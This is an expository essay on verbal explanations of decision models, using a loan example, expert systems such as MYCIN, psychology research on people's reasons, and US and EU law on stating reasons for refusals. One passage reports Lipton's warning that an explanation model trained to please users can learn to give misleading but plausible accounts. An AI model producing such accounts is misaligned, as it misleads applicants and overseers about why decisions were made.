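# Explaining a model's decisions in words: why users ask for it and how it is done

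## Predictions, explanations and justifications

A decision model is a computer model whose prediction someone uses to decide, for example, whether to grant a loan, which disease a patient has, or whether a card payment is fraudulent. Such models usually return only a number or a label. A verbal explanation describes in ordinary sentences what led the model to its output, while other methods use charts, heat maps or tables of numbers.

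A lender might use a model to estimate the chance that an applicant will fail to repay a loan, or default. For one applicant, the model's four inputs are 85% of available credit used, 2 late payments, a credit history of 3 years and an income of 54,000. The model puts her chance of default at 60%. The lender refuses anyone above 30%, so it refuses her. Real credit scores use similar inputs. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trained its models on debt ratio, number of late payments and average age of accounts, among other inputs.

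"Your score was above 30%" explains how the lender's rule applied, but not why the model estimated a 60% risk of default. Another applicant, with hardly any debt and six late payments, might also score 60%, and the two would need different explanations. Evidence that the model is accurate does not explain the estimate either. The lender could check the model against thousands of past loans and find that about six in ten applicants with this score defaulted. Lipton points out that such checks need only the predictions and the true outcomes, so people who also ask for an interpretation must want something the checks do not provide.

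### Explanation and justification

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research from philosophy and psychology, Miller (2018) treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. He adopts the view that such questions are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, and often leave the other thing unsaid. A refused loan applicant may want to know why the lender refused her rather than approving her, why it refused her but approved her brother, or why it refused her this year after approving her last year. Her heavy use of credit could answer the first question but not the second, if her brother uses just as much.

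Miller also distinguishes explaining from merely extracting and displaying causes. The lender could print the model's whole formula with the applicant's four values filled in. That would be complete, but few applicants would understand from it why they were refused a loan.

Miller, following a survey by Biran and Cotton, defines a justification as showing why a decision is good, without necessarily describing how anyone reached it. The lender might write that people who already use most of their credit have little room left when an unexpected bill arrives, and that a further loan could leave them worse off. This would be just as sensible if the model ignored credit use entirely. An explanation, such as "Your credit use raised the estimate more than any other input", makes a claim about this model and this application that a calculation can show to be false.

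Not everyone distinguishes the two words in this way. Biran and McKeown (2017), in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, use "justification" for a text that helps users see why a system made its prediction and decide whether they agree. The text describes the evidence rather than the model, but they build it from the inputs' contributions to the prediction, so it is partly an explanation by the definitions above.

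Most explanations of decision models are post-hoc, meaning that a separate step produces them after the prediction. The loan model returns only the 60%, and another procedure works out what to tell the applicant. Lipton contrasts this with transparency, which in its strictest form means that a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and the model's parameters in a reasonable time. An applicant could do that for a weighted sum of four inputs, but nobody could do it for thousands of inputs, however simple the formula, which is why Lipton denies that linear models and decision trees are inherently interpretable.

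Post-hoc explanation lets the lender keep whichever model predicts best. But it adds a second source of error, since the explanation can be wrong even when the prediction is right. A true explanation can also be inadequate. Lipton's earlier KDnuggets article, *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, raises the case of a model with a million inputs and the evidence spread across all of them. A sentence naming the few largest contributions would be correct about those inputs but give a poor picture of the prediction.

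### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers commonly judge an explanation by its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that researchers often confuse the two.

Suppose that the applicant's short credit history accounted for nearly all of her 60%, and that the late payments barely affected it. "We refused you because you have paid late twice" would then be plausible but unfaithful. Almost anyone would accept it, but the applicant might pay every bill on time for the next six months and still be refused.

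An explanation can also sound wrong but be faithful to the model. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. "Asthma lowered this patient's risk" would sound wrong to most doctors, but it would be a faithful explanation of the prediction. Asthma patients in the data died less often because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, those patients would have lost the treatment that had kept them alive. An explanation method tuned to sound sensible would probably have left out the effect of asthma, which the hospital needed to know about.

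Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the accompanying explanation, and believes that it reflects how the model reasoned. They argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because anyone who understood the model that well would not need the explanation.

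They also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful. An explanation approximates what the model did, so it loses information and will be inaccurate for some inputs. They therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given use. That degree is still difficult to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because researchers can assess it only through indirect measures, each with its own assumptions, and the results vary across tasks and models.

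There is some disagreement about whether plausibility is a proper goal. Miller allows that where the aim is to generate trust, persuading people that a decision is correct "could in some case be considered more important" than conveying its true cause. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue, because persuasion is a goal of whoever supplies the explanation, not a measure of the explanation's quality. The loan example seems to favour the second view. The lender would like the applicant to accept the refusal quietly, but she would like to know what to change or dispute, and a persuasive but false explanation serves only the lender. Miller also notes this conflict of aims but doesn't draw the same conclusion.

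### A second model that does the explaining

A short passage of Lipton's paper describes using a separate text-writing model to produce explanations. Lipton notes that "Humans often justify decisions verbally" and suggests, by analogy, that developers might train one model to make predictions and another to generate an explanation in words. The second might be something like a recurrent neural network, which was then a common design for producing text. In the lender's case, the first model would produce the 60%, and the second would take in the application and the result and write the letter. Lipton cited a game-playing system and a recommender that drew on product reviews as existing work in this direction.

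Lipton acknowledges that the processes by which humans make decisions and the processes by which they explain them "may be distinct", which complicates the analogy with people. A loan officer, for example, may turn an applicant down on a general impression and then look through the file for a reason because the form requires one. If people work like that, human explanations are themselves post-hoc, and a machine modelled on people would have the same gap between deciding and explaining.

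Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, had reported something similar among physicians. When asked to justify medical rules they believed and followed, they very often could not say why the rules were correct. Other answers were so slow and tentative that the physicians were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. Clancey did not conclude that the rules were bad. Experts skip the intermediate steps because these stay the same from one patient to the next. Whether someone can fluently explain a decision is therefore only weak evidence of whether the decision is right.

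Lipton warns that developers who optimise explanations "to placate subjective demands" may, deliberately or not, train a system to produce misleading but plausible accounts. Suppose the lender scores each refusal letter by how satisfied the recipient says she is, and trains the letter-writing model to raise that score. The score does not depend on what the loan model did. If a sentence about late payments calms people better than one about short credit histories, training will favour the sentence about late payments, even if no one intended to deceive.

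Lipton adds that people already do this. Institutions have attributed their hiring and college admissions decisions to virtues such as leadership or originality, which often disguised racial or gender discrimination. For decisions that people should be able to contest, one safeguard the paper proposes is to base reasons on claims that someone could show to be false. "Two late payments" meets this standard because the applicant can check it against her bank records, whereas "your overall credit profile" is too vague to disprove.

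### What expert systems could and could not say

Programs that explained themselves in English existed long before these debates. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s worked from if-then rules programmers had collected from specialists. The best known, MYCIN, was developed at Stanford to advise physicians on infections and antibiotics. Its explanations began as a debugging aid, according to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the project. One command displayed the program's current rule in the programming language LISP, and the group realised that an English version would be useful to physicians.

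*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how the medical consultation program MYCIN generated explanations. Programmers wrote every rule from 60 basic functions, each with a fill-in-the-blank template, so the program could turn any rule into English. A physician prompted to say whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital could type WHY to see the relevant rule. The program listed what the consultation had already established about the organism (its staining, shape and need for oxygen) and stated that if the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, there was "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" for a particular family of bacteria. Typing WHY again displayed the rule that required that conclusion, and typing HOW showed the grounds for any fact on the list.

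These explanations were almost guaranteed to be faithful, because the program displayed the same rules it used. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) contrasts this with "canned text", sentences that a programmer writes in advance and attaches to parts of a program. If someone later changes the code without updating the text, the program will describe something it no longer does.

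MYCIN lacked justifications for its rules. One rule barred the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under 8 years old. The drug settles in developing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but Clancey notes that this reason appeared nowhere in the rules. Swartout found the same limit in a program from MIT that set doses of the heart drug digitalis. It could print that it had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 because of high calcium, but not that high calcium, like digitalis itself, makes dangerous heart rhythms more likely. The programmers had known this when they wrote the code, but the code could run without it.

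Swartout's remedy was XPLAIN, a system that wrote the dosing program itself. It worked from causal facts about the heart and the drug, and from general principles of treatment, such as giving less of a drug when something in the patient enhances its harmful effects. XPLAIN recorded how it derived each step from this knowledge. When a physician asked why the new program asked for a potassium reading, the system explained that low potassium and digitalis both push the heart towards the same dangerous rhythm, and then how this affected the dose. Swartout credited the improvement far more to that record than to any better handling of English.

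Biran and McKeown are less critical of the older systems, and argue that showing how a rule-based program reached its conclusion was often enough for users to judge it. Both assessments can be right, since much depends on what the reader already knows. A specialist who sees the tetracycline rule can supply the missing reason from memory, but a medical student cannot. This gap became obvious when Clancey tried to teach students from MYCIN's rules.

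Machine learning made it harder to show the rule behind a decision. The loan model's weights come from fitting past loans, so the model may have no readable rule, and no specialist had a reason for choosing the weights. Biran and McKeown conclude that, for most users, even a fully open account of how such a model works no longer justifies its prediction.

The words therefore have to come from somewhere else, and developers now have four main ways of producing them. The first is to calculate how much each input raised or lowered the prediction and print a fixed sentence for each of the largest contributions. The second is to give those calculated contributions to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, which writes them up as prose. The third, which follows Lipton's suggestion most directly, is to train a model on explanations that people have written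 so that it produces similar ones for new cases. The fourth, available when a language model makes the decision itself, is for the user to ask it for its reasons.

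## Why people want reasons in words

People other than the applicant might also ask why the model put her risk at 60%. A loan officer may have to decide whether to follow the model, a manager may have to defend the refusal after a complaint, and an auditor may have to judge whether the lender's refusals as a whole are sound. An explanation in sentences suits some of these purposes better than others.

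### Who is asking

The applicant can use reasons to dispute the refusal or to improve her chances next time. To dispute it, she needs facts she can check and, as Lipton points out, some way of getting the decision changed if they are wrong. A short letter serves this purpose as well as any chart. To improve her chances, she needs to know what would bring the estimate below 30%. A sentence about paying off part of her debt might tell her that, but a bar chart showing how far each input raised or lowered the estimate does not. If she has several options to compare, a table or an online calculator would help her more than a paragraph.

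Lenders have some reason to be wary of giving such advice. As Lipton notes, people can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before. If the applicant's bank doubled her limit, her credit use would fall from 85% to 42.5%, but she would be no better able to repay a loan.

Lipton compares professionals who take advice from a model to a PhD student who asks her adviser where to submit a paper. If the adviser names a conference without giving a reason, the student cannot combine the adviser's knowledge with her own. A loan officer who sees only "60%" has the same problem. One sentence about the applicant's credit use would let him consider something the model has no input for, such as a hospital bill that her insurer is about to refund. But he may read fifty such sentences a day. Miller infers from research on learning that people need fewer explanations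 as they get used to a system, and that explaining every decision may eventually distract them. An experienced officer might do better with four bars that always appear in the same order than with sentences.

Managers and officials have to answer to people who ask in words, such as customers, directors or a court, and some lending laws require stated reasons. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, imagines a council that bans tall buildings. Stating the two or three considerations that weighed with the majority, such as protecting the area's recreational facilities, would be far more useful than scanning the members' brains before the vote. The lender's manager also has to justify the policy of refusing everyone above 30%, and no calculation from the applicant's four inputs will supply that justification.

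Explanations in words are least useful to auditors. A lender could truthfully cite high credit use in ten thousand refusal letters without revealing that it refuses one group of people far more often than another. To detect this, an auditor needs tables of outcomes and a way of running the model on altered applications. Zerilli mentions a tool used in several American states to predict reoffending, which took in 137 variables. Researchers found they could predict its results from just two, the offender's age and number of previous convictions. An auditor could not learn this from the reasons given for one prisoner's score.

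*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes people who need the mechanism from people who need the gist. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, a mechanic wants to know that the software detected an irregular flow of fuel, while the driver only needs to know that the car should go to a mechanic. The auditor, like the mechanic, needs the mechanism. The applicant, like the driver, needs a simple account, but it should include one or two exact facts because she cannot dispute a gist.

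### What people can do with a sentence

People mostly ask for explanations when something surprises them. Miller traces this to a need to predict and control what happens next. For example, an applicant who expected a loan and did not get one has to correct her picture of how lenders decide. Miller adopts the psychologist Denis Hilton's theory that explaining has two stages. Someone first works out the causes, then tells another person about them in a conversation that succeeds by "closing a gap in his or her knowledge".

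Hilton took his rules of conversation from the philosopher Paul Grice. Under Grice's maxims, speakers should say only what they believe and have evidence for, say as much as the listener needs and no more, keep to what is relevant, and be clear, brief and orderly. A refusal letter breaks the first maxim if it gives the late payments as the reason when nobody has checked whether they affected the estimate, and it breaks the second if it lists all four inputs with equal emphasis.

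Miller describes an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues in which people followed these rules. Participants read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight, and then explained the assault to someone else. Some believed their listener already knew about George, and others believed the listener already knew about the circumstances of the fight. Participants tended to pick a single unusual cause that they thought the listener had not heard of, so the two groups explained the same event differently. The lender could likewise leave the applicant's income out of the letter if it barely affected the estimate, because she already knows it.

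Miller argues that explanations need not be verbal and that Grice's maxims apply equally to pictures, so a designer could highlight one bar in a chart. Words have a clearer advantage in explaining contrasts. An applicant may want to know why a lender rejected her this year after approving her last year. A chart of contributions compares her with a reference case, often an average applicant, whereas "Last year you had no late payments" answers her question directly. If she doesn't say what comparison she has in mind, Miller suggests assuming the normal case. A patient diagnosed with glaucoma, for example, would be told how she differs from typical people without the disease.

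Words also let the lender state a rule and its exceptions. A chart can show a cutoff at 30%, but it takes a sentence to explain that officers may approve someone above it who offers a guarantor. Sentences are also easier to pass on. The applicant can read one to an adviser over the phone or copy it into a complaint, but she would have to put a chart into words first.

People also need words to dispute a decision, and they seem to expect disputes. Miller reports research by Antaki and Leudar, who found that most statements in everyday explanations back up a claim that the listener might challenge. Their example is "The water is hot because the central heating is on." This is an explanation to someone who already knows that the water is hot, but an argument that it must be hot to someone who doubts it. "You are a high risk because you use 85% of your credit" works the same way. The lender may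 intend it to explain the model's estimate, but an applicant who has never missed a mortgage payment will hear a weak argument that they are a high risk.

Small changes of wording also show whether the speaker shares a belief. According to studies by Malle and colleagues that Miller reviews, people who say "She went back because she thinks the key is in the house" leave open whether they agree with her, while people who drop "she thinks" usually do agree. A loan officer who tells an applicant "You are a high risk" adopts the model's estimate as his own. Saying "The model rates you as a high risk" does not commit him to the estimate, which may be more honest if he has not checked it.

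These strengths also have drawbacks, because mentioning something implies that it matters. In experiments by Tetlock and Boettger, which Miller also covers, people predicted a student's grades from the hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. When the researchers added irrelevant details about him, the predictions became less extreme in both cases. The effect disappeared in a later study when researchers told participants that the details came at random from the student's history. So a letter that mentions the applicant's income for completeness will weaken the point about her credit use, and may make her think she earns too little.

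Short explanations can also mislead. In research by Lombrozo, people explaining a patient's symptoms often preferred one disease to several separate ones, even when given figures showing that the separate diseases were more likely. People might accept "You were refused because of your credit use" just as readily when three inputs mattered about equally. But readers do notice some omissions. Miller reports a study of a song recommender in which accurate but incomplete explanations were the least popular and led to more requests for clarification.

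The word "because" can also mislead readers. Miller concludes that people find statistical generalisations unsatisfying unless a cause comes with them. A letter stating that people often default when they use most of their credit would leave many readers asking why. The model contains no answer, since it learned only that high credit use and default go together. "Because" can truthfully mean that credit use raised the model's estimate, but readers may well take it to mean that credit use makes people default.

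### How well people know their own reasons

The demand for verbal reasons is based on the assumptions that people can usually say why they decided something and that a model should be able to do the same. Psychologists have disputed the first assumption for half a century.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. On this view, people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly cause it, rather than by remembering how they made it. Their explanation is right only when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

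In a well-known demonstration, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked directly. A similar survey of 378 people, with four different nightgowns, also found an effect of position.

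In another experiment, 81 male students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, among other things, a detergent. Learning the related pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs, but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When Nisbett and Wilson asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that these had probably affected them, but the number who agreed had little relation to the number actually affected.

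Two of their other results are more relevant to official decisions. In one study, students watched an interview with a college teacher who behaved warmly in one version and coldly in another. Those who saw the cold version mostly found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, though these were essentially the same in both. They denied that disliking him had affected those ratings and said instead that his accent and manner had made them dislike him. A loan officer could make the same mistake about an applicant.

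The other result supports the theory about where such reports come from. Students read a passage from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby, with or without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact, but 86% of the students who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who read the version without it predicted much the same effect, so an outsider could have guessed what the readers reported about themselves.

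Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their experiments cannot show how often people are wrong in general. They add that they chose badly, since most of the influences they expected to matter had no effect and many that they expected to be irrelevant had an effect.

These experiments compared groups, so they could not show that any particular shopper had given a false reason. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to show this for individuals in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more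 than 26% by any measure, including interviews afterwards.

Most participants explained why they had chosen a face they had in fact rejected. Independent raters found these explanations as emotional, specific and confident as explanations of real choices. Some participants cited features that only the rejected face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had picked, such as a smile when the photograph in their hand showed a solemn woman. At least a few were therefore reporting something true about their real choice. *Choice Blindness* (2006), a doctoral dissertation from Lund University, describes a supermarket version of the experiment with jam and tea, in which shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

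### The case for the defence

Critics have challenged both lines of research. In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, Adair and Spinner (1981) concluded that Nisbett and Wilson had reviewed earlier work selectively and that demand characteristics undermined their data. Demand characteristics are cues in an experiment that suggest to participants how they should respond. For example, an interviewer who asks which of four pairs of stockings is best implies that one of them is. Shoppers who saw no difference may have felt obliged to name a pair and then find a reason.

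A philosophical reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with its psychological causes. A shopper might know that she compared the feel of the stockings and settled on the last pair, without knowing that its position influenced her. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help much with decision models, because the applicant is asking about causes when she asks which inputs affected the estimate.

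There is also evidence that people notice more swaps than they report. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran computer versions of the experiment with 64 people and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not the participant reported the swap. Only 11 people in the first experiment supplied data for the unreported swaps, and a wider pupil does not prove that someone could have put the mismatch into words. But other studies suggest the same. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a replication in Singapore, the 32 participants reported 16.9% of swaps immediately, but 75% of them had reported at least one after the experimenters asked about problems at the end. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, people reported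 18.9% of 238 swaps immediately and 60.9% at some point.

Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the original experiment had ruled out fear of speaking up. The later findings make that harder to accept as a general answer. If Grassi and colleagues are right, many participants knew they were holding the wrong picture and invented reasons for choosing it anyway. They would then have known what they had chosen but not been candid about it, and their stated reasons would be no better as evidence of why they chose than if they had missed the swap.

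The strongest evidence for the accuracy of people's own reports comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Its five studies had 1,144 participants, some of whom made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine attributes, and then rated how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers fitted mathematical models to the choices to estimate the weights people had actually used. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, stated and estimated weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in the two studies of homes, and at 0.57 in the study of films.

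About half the participants in the housing studies had an easy task, because they relied on a single attribute and only had to name it. Without those participants, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen all of those choices, which suggests that they were not just guessing from their own behaviour. They were less reliable about how they had combined the attributes, such as whether they had weighed all of them or used a shortcut. Morris and colleagues, who found that only 40% of their participants added up weighted attributes, blame some earlier pessimism on studies that assumed everyone does.

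These results are compatible. People could see the homes' attributes on the screen and knew they were supposed to weigh them, whereas no one would regard the position of a pair of stockings as a reason. A loan officer can therefore probably report fairly accurately that credit use mattered more to him than income. He is much less likely to know that an applicant's accent put him off, although a rejected applicant would most want to know about that influence.

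A theory of reasoning from the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber would explain much of this. They argue that people give reasons mainly to justify themselves and persuade others, rather than to examine how they reached a decision. People readily find reasons for their own side and rarely look hard for flaws in them, but they judge other people's reasons more strictly. If so, stated reasons are most useful when someone who disagrees can examine them. The applicant can check whether she paid late twice, and she can argue that two late payments are a poor ground for refusal. But only someone with access to the model can check whether the late payments affected the estimate.

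### One standard or two

If people's own reasons are this unreliable, it may seem unfair to ask more of a model. Zerilli argues that a machine that takes over a person's job should be held to the same norms unless there is some special reason not to. Courts, councils and companies explain their decisions by citing what they believed and wanted, and nobody asks them to describe the neurons involved. A large neural network is hard to understand in much the same way as a brain, so on this view a similar kind of explanation should usually be enough.

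Zerilli also argues that an explanation is often good enough for judging whether a decision was justified if it is brief and lets people predict what the system will do. For example, one image classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The explanation "It treats snow as a sign of a wolf" leaves out nearly all of the network's calculations, but it is enough to show that the classification had no good basis. Zerilli asks that the predictions be at least as accurate as those we could make from the reasons human decision-makers give.

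There are exceptions. Engineers need a deeper explanation to repair a malfunction, and so does anyone faced with a correlation that existing knowledge can't explain. Zerilli also expects fuller explanations of simple systems, because these are easy to give. The loan model has four inputs, so this last exception might well apply to it.

Judging an explanation by how well it predicts a model's decisions suits a reviewer better than an applicant. Zerilli considers a model that predicts reoffending from criminal history and age, both of which correlate with race. An explanation that cited race would be misleading because the model doesn't use race as an input, but he still counts it as valuable if it predicted the scores well. Similarly, if a lender's model considers credit use but not housing, and tenants tend to use more of their credit than homeowners, "We refused you because you rent" might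 predict the refusals quite accurately. But the applicant could buy a house and get the same estimate as before.

Zerilli also doubts that anyone can measure how faithfully people's stated reasons reflect their motives, and sees no basis for thinking that a model's reasons would be less faithful, partly because models of this kind are too simple to have hidden motives. Morris and colleagues have since measured this for one type of choice, and people did rather well, so the human standard may be higher than it sounds. The point about motives is also weaker when a separate step produces the words. The loan model has no hidden motives, but the lender decides what goes into the letter and may have something to hide.

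The argument for a higher standard is that a model is easier to test than a person. Nisbett and Wilson needed dozens of shoppers to detect the effect of position, and Johansson and colleagues needed a conjuring trick. The lender can change the applicant's late payments from two to none, leave everything else alone, and run the model again. It can repeat this test on her case as often as it likes, and earlier runs don't affect later ones. No such test exists for a loan officer, so people have to accept uncertain reasons from him, but that doesn't justify accepting them from a model.

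A faulty explanation in an automated letter can also mislead more people than an officer who misdescribes his reasons, because it goes to every applicant who triggers it. Citing disguised discrimination in hiring and admissions, Lipton warns developers who imitate human explanation not to "reproduce pathological behavior at scale".

Lipton is also wary of demanding too much. Doctors might trust a simple model more readily, but patients would lose out if a more accurate one could have improved their care. This is a good objection to banning complicated models, but a weak one to testing the reasons lenders and hospitals give for their predictions, since testing an explanation doesn't make the prediction less accurate. The standard for human explanations therefore seems about right for form, which means giving a few causes in ordinary words that answer the person's question. It is too low for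 truth, because a lender can check whether late payments affected the decision before telling the applicant that they did.

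## What the law requires a stated reason to contain

When lenders in the United States refuse an applicant, they must name the main facts that counted against that person. A lender that wrote only "Your score was above 30%" would be breaking the law. European Union law goes further in one respect by also entitling people to learn how an automated system used their data.

### The American rule

The American duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress passed in 1974 to prevent discrimination in lending and expanded in 1976. A lender that turns someone down must give a written statement of specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get one. The same applies when it closes an account, worsens the terms or refuses to raise a credit limit. The details are in Regulation B, which a federal agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), maintains along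 with official comments on how to read it.

Under Regulation B, the statement "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)" for the decision. The regulation explicitly rules out answering that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards or policies, or that she did not reach a qualifying score. Those answers would be true of the refused loan applicant, but they would not help her dispute the refusal or improve her chances next time.

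Congress intended stated reasons to help people improve their credit or correct a lender's mistake. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular on complex models, quotes a Senate report from the 1970s that made this argument. Courts have added that lenders who know they must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate.

According to the official comments, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may cite only factors the system scored, and may not leave out any that was a principal reason. This holds even if the applicant cannot see what the factor has to do with repaying a loan, and the comments give "age of automobile" as an example. If a model counted an old car heavily against someone, the lender has to mention the car,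 and may not cite late payments instead just because they seem more plausible.

The law requires much less detail about how a factor counted. The comments allow a lender to name a factor without explaining how or why it hurt the application. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide from the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes the official example, in which a notice may give "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A lender could likewise write "length of credit history" without telling the applicant that three years was too short. In *Regulation B*, an article for bank compliance staff, Moyer sensibly advises lenders to make clear what the applicant would need to fix, though the comments don't require this.

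Moyer also notes that the regulation sets no number of reasons, though more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. With a model like Lipton's, which had a million inputs, a lender would struggle to identify the principal reasons, and Regulation B leaves the choice of ranking method to the lender.

Lenders also have to distinguish these reasons from the factors behind an applicant's credit score. Under another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on a credit score must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. But the score may be only one of several things the lender considered. If a lender refused someone with a mediocre score mainly because her income was too low for the loan, the factors behind the score would not include income. Under the official comments, a lender therefore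 cannot substitute those factors for its own reasons.

### Complex models and ready-made reasons

In its 2022 circular, the CFPB considered lenders whose models are too complex for the lender to identify accurately the reasons for a refusal. It concluded that the duty to give specific and accurate reasons still applies to them in full. A lender may not use a model for credit decisions if the model prevents it from giving such reasons, and it cannot defend itself by saying that it does not understand its own methods.

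In an endnote to the circular, the CFPB said that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models". This comes close to a legal test of faithfulness, but the CFPB did not say how lenders should validate the approximation or how close it has to be. A lender could therefore follow the circular conscientiously and still not know whether its explanations were good enough.

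One of the sample forms that the CFPB supplies with Regulation B has a checklist of common reasons, such as an incomplete application or too few credit references, and a space for others. A second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), considered whether lenders using artificial intelligence could rely on this checklist when its reasons did not match the real ones. The CFPB's answer, quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023), was that the checklist is enough "only if the reasons disclosed are specific and indicate the principal reason(s)". The CFPB issued the circular in September 2023 and printed it in the Federal Register the following April.

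The official comments already forbade lenders from ticking the closest box when the true reason is missing from the form. In the loan example, the closest box to "uses 85% of available credit" is probably "Excessive obligations in relation to income". But someone with a high income and one small credit card could use 85% of her limit and owe almost nothing relative to her income. If the lender ticked that box, she might look for a better-paid job when paying off the card would have helped more. The lender should write in the real reason.

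### What still applies after the withdrawals

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency gave three general reasons: it now wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back its own enforcement, and it did not think companies' reliance on the old guidance was a reason to keep it. The agency said the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, kept by the law firm Morgan Lewis, still listed both circulars as withdrawn in April 2026.

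The duty to state reasons survived the withdrawals. As the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, points out, the circulars only interpreted the law, and the act, Regulation B and the official comments all stayed the same (NCLC (2025)). The notice disputes an earlier opinion about fees for account information and claims that much of the guidance went beyond the law, so NCLC slightly overstates its case when it says the notice criticised no specific interpretation. However, the notice makes no such criticism of the two circulars on reasons, and they mostly quoted rules that still bind lenders.

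Lenders no longer have the CFPB's explicit statement that complexity is no excuse, or its warning about post-hoc methods. Courts can still reach the same conclusions from the regulation, which makes no exception for complicated models. Enforcement may change more, because the CFPB announced that it would not prioritize pursuing companies that departed from the withdrawn guidance. That leaves more of the enforcement to other regulators, the states and applicants who sue.

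The CFPB then amended Regulation B. Its final rule of April 2026, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), concerns three other matters: discouraging people from applying, special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, and disparate impact, which occurs when a policy that looks neutral falls more heavily on a protected group. The rule removed the "effects test" that had let people challenge such policies under the regulation. It took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The CFPB's web page, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, still lists notification of adverse action among the subjects the regulation covers.

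The loss of the effects test matters because even accurate refusal letters do not show whether a lender turns down one group far more often than another. The page also describes a May 2026 rule that stopped requiring lenders to report to the government why they refused small businesses. Those reports could have shown such patterns.

### A phone contract in Austria

The leading European case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer not creditworthy enough. The customer asked how the assessment worked. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained it adequately, but the authority responsible for enforcing that ruling decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already done enough. The dispute then reached the Court of Justice of the European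 Union, which ruled on 27 February 2025 (Case C-203/22).

The customer relied on Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It entitles people who are subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court interpreted this as a right to have the company explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach a particular result. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used and how. Otherwise they could not effectively exercise their right under the GDPR to express their point of view and contest the decision.

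The Court held that a company does not meet this standard by handing over a complex mathematical formula or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. This matches Miller's distinction between explaining and merely displaying causes.

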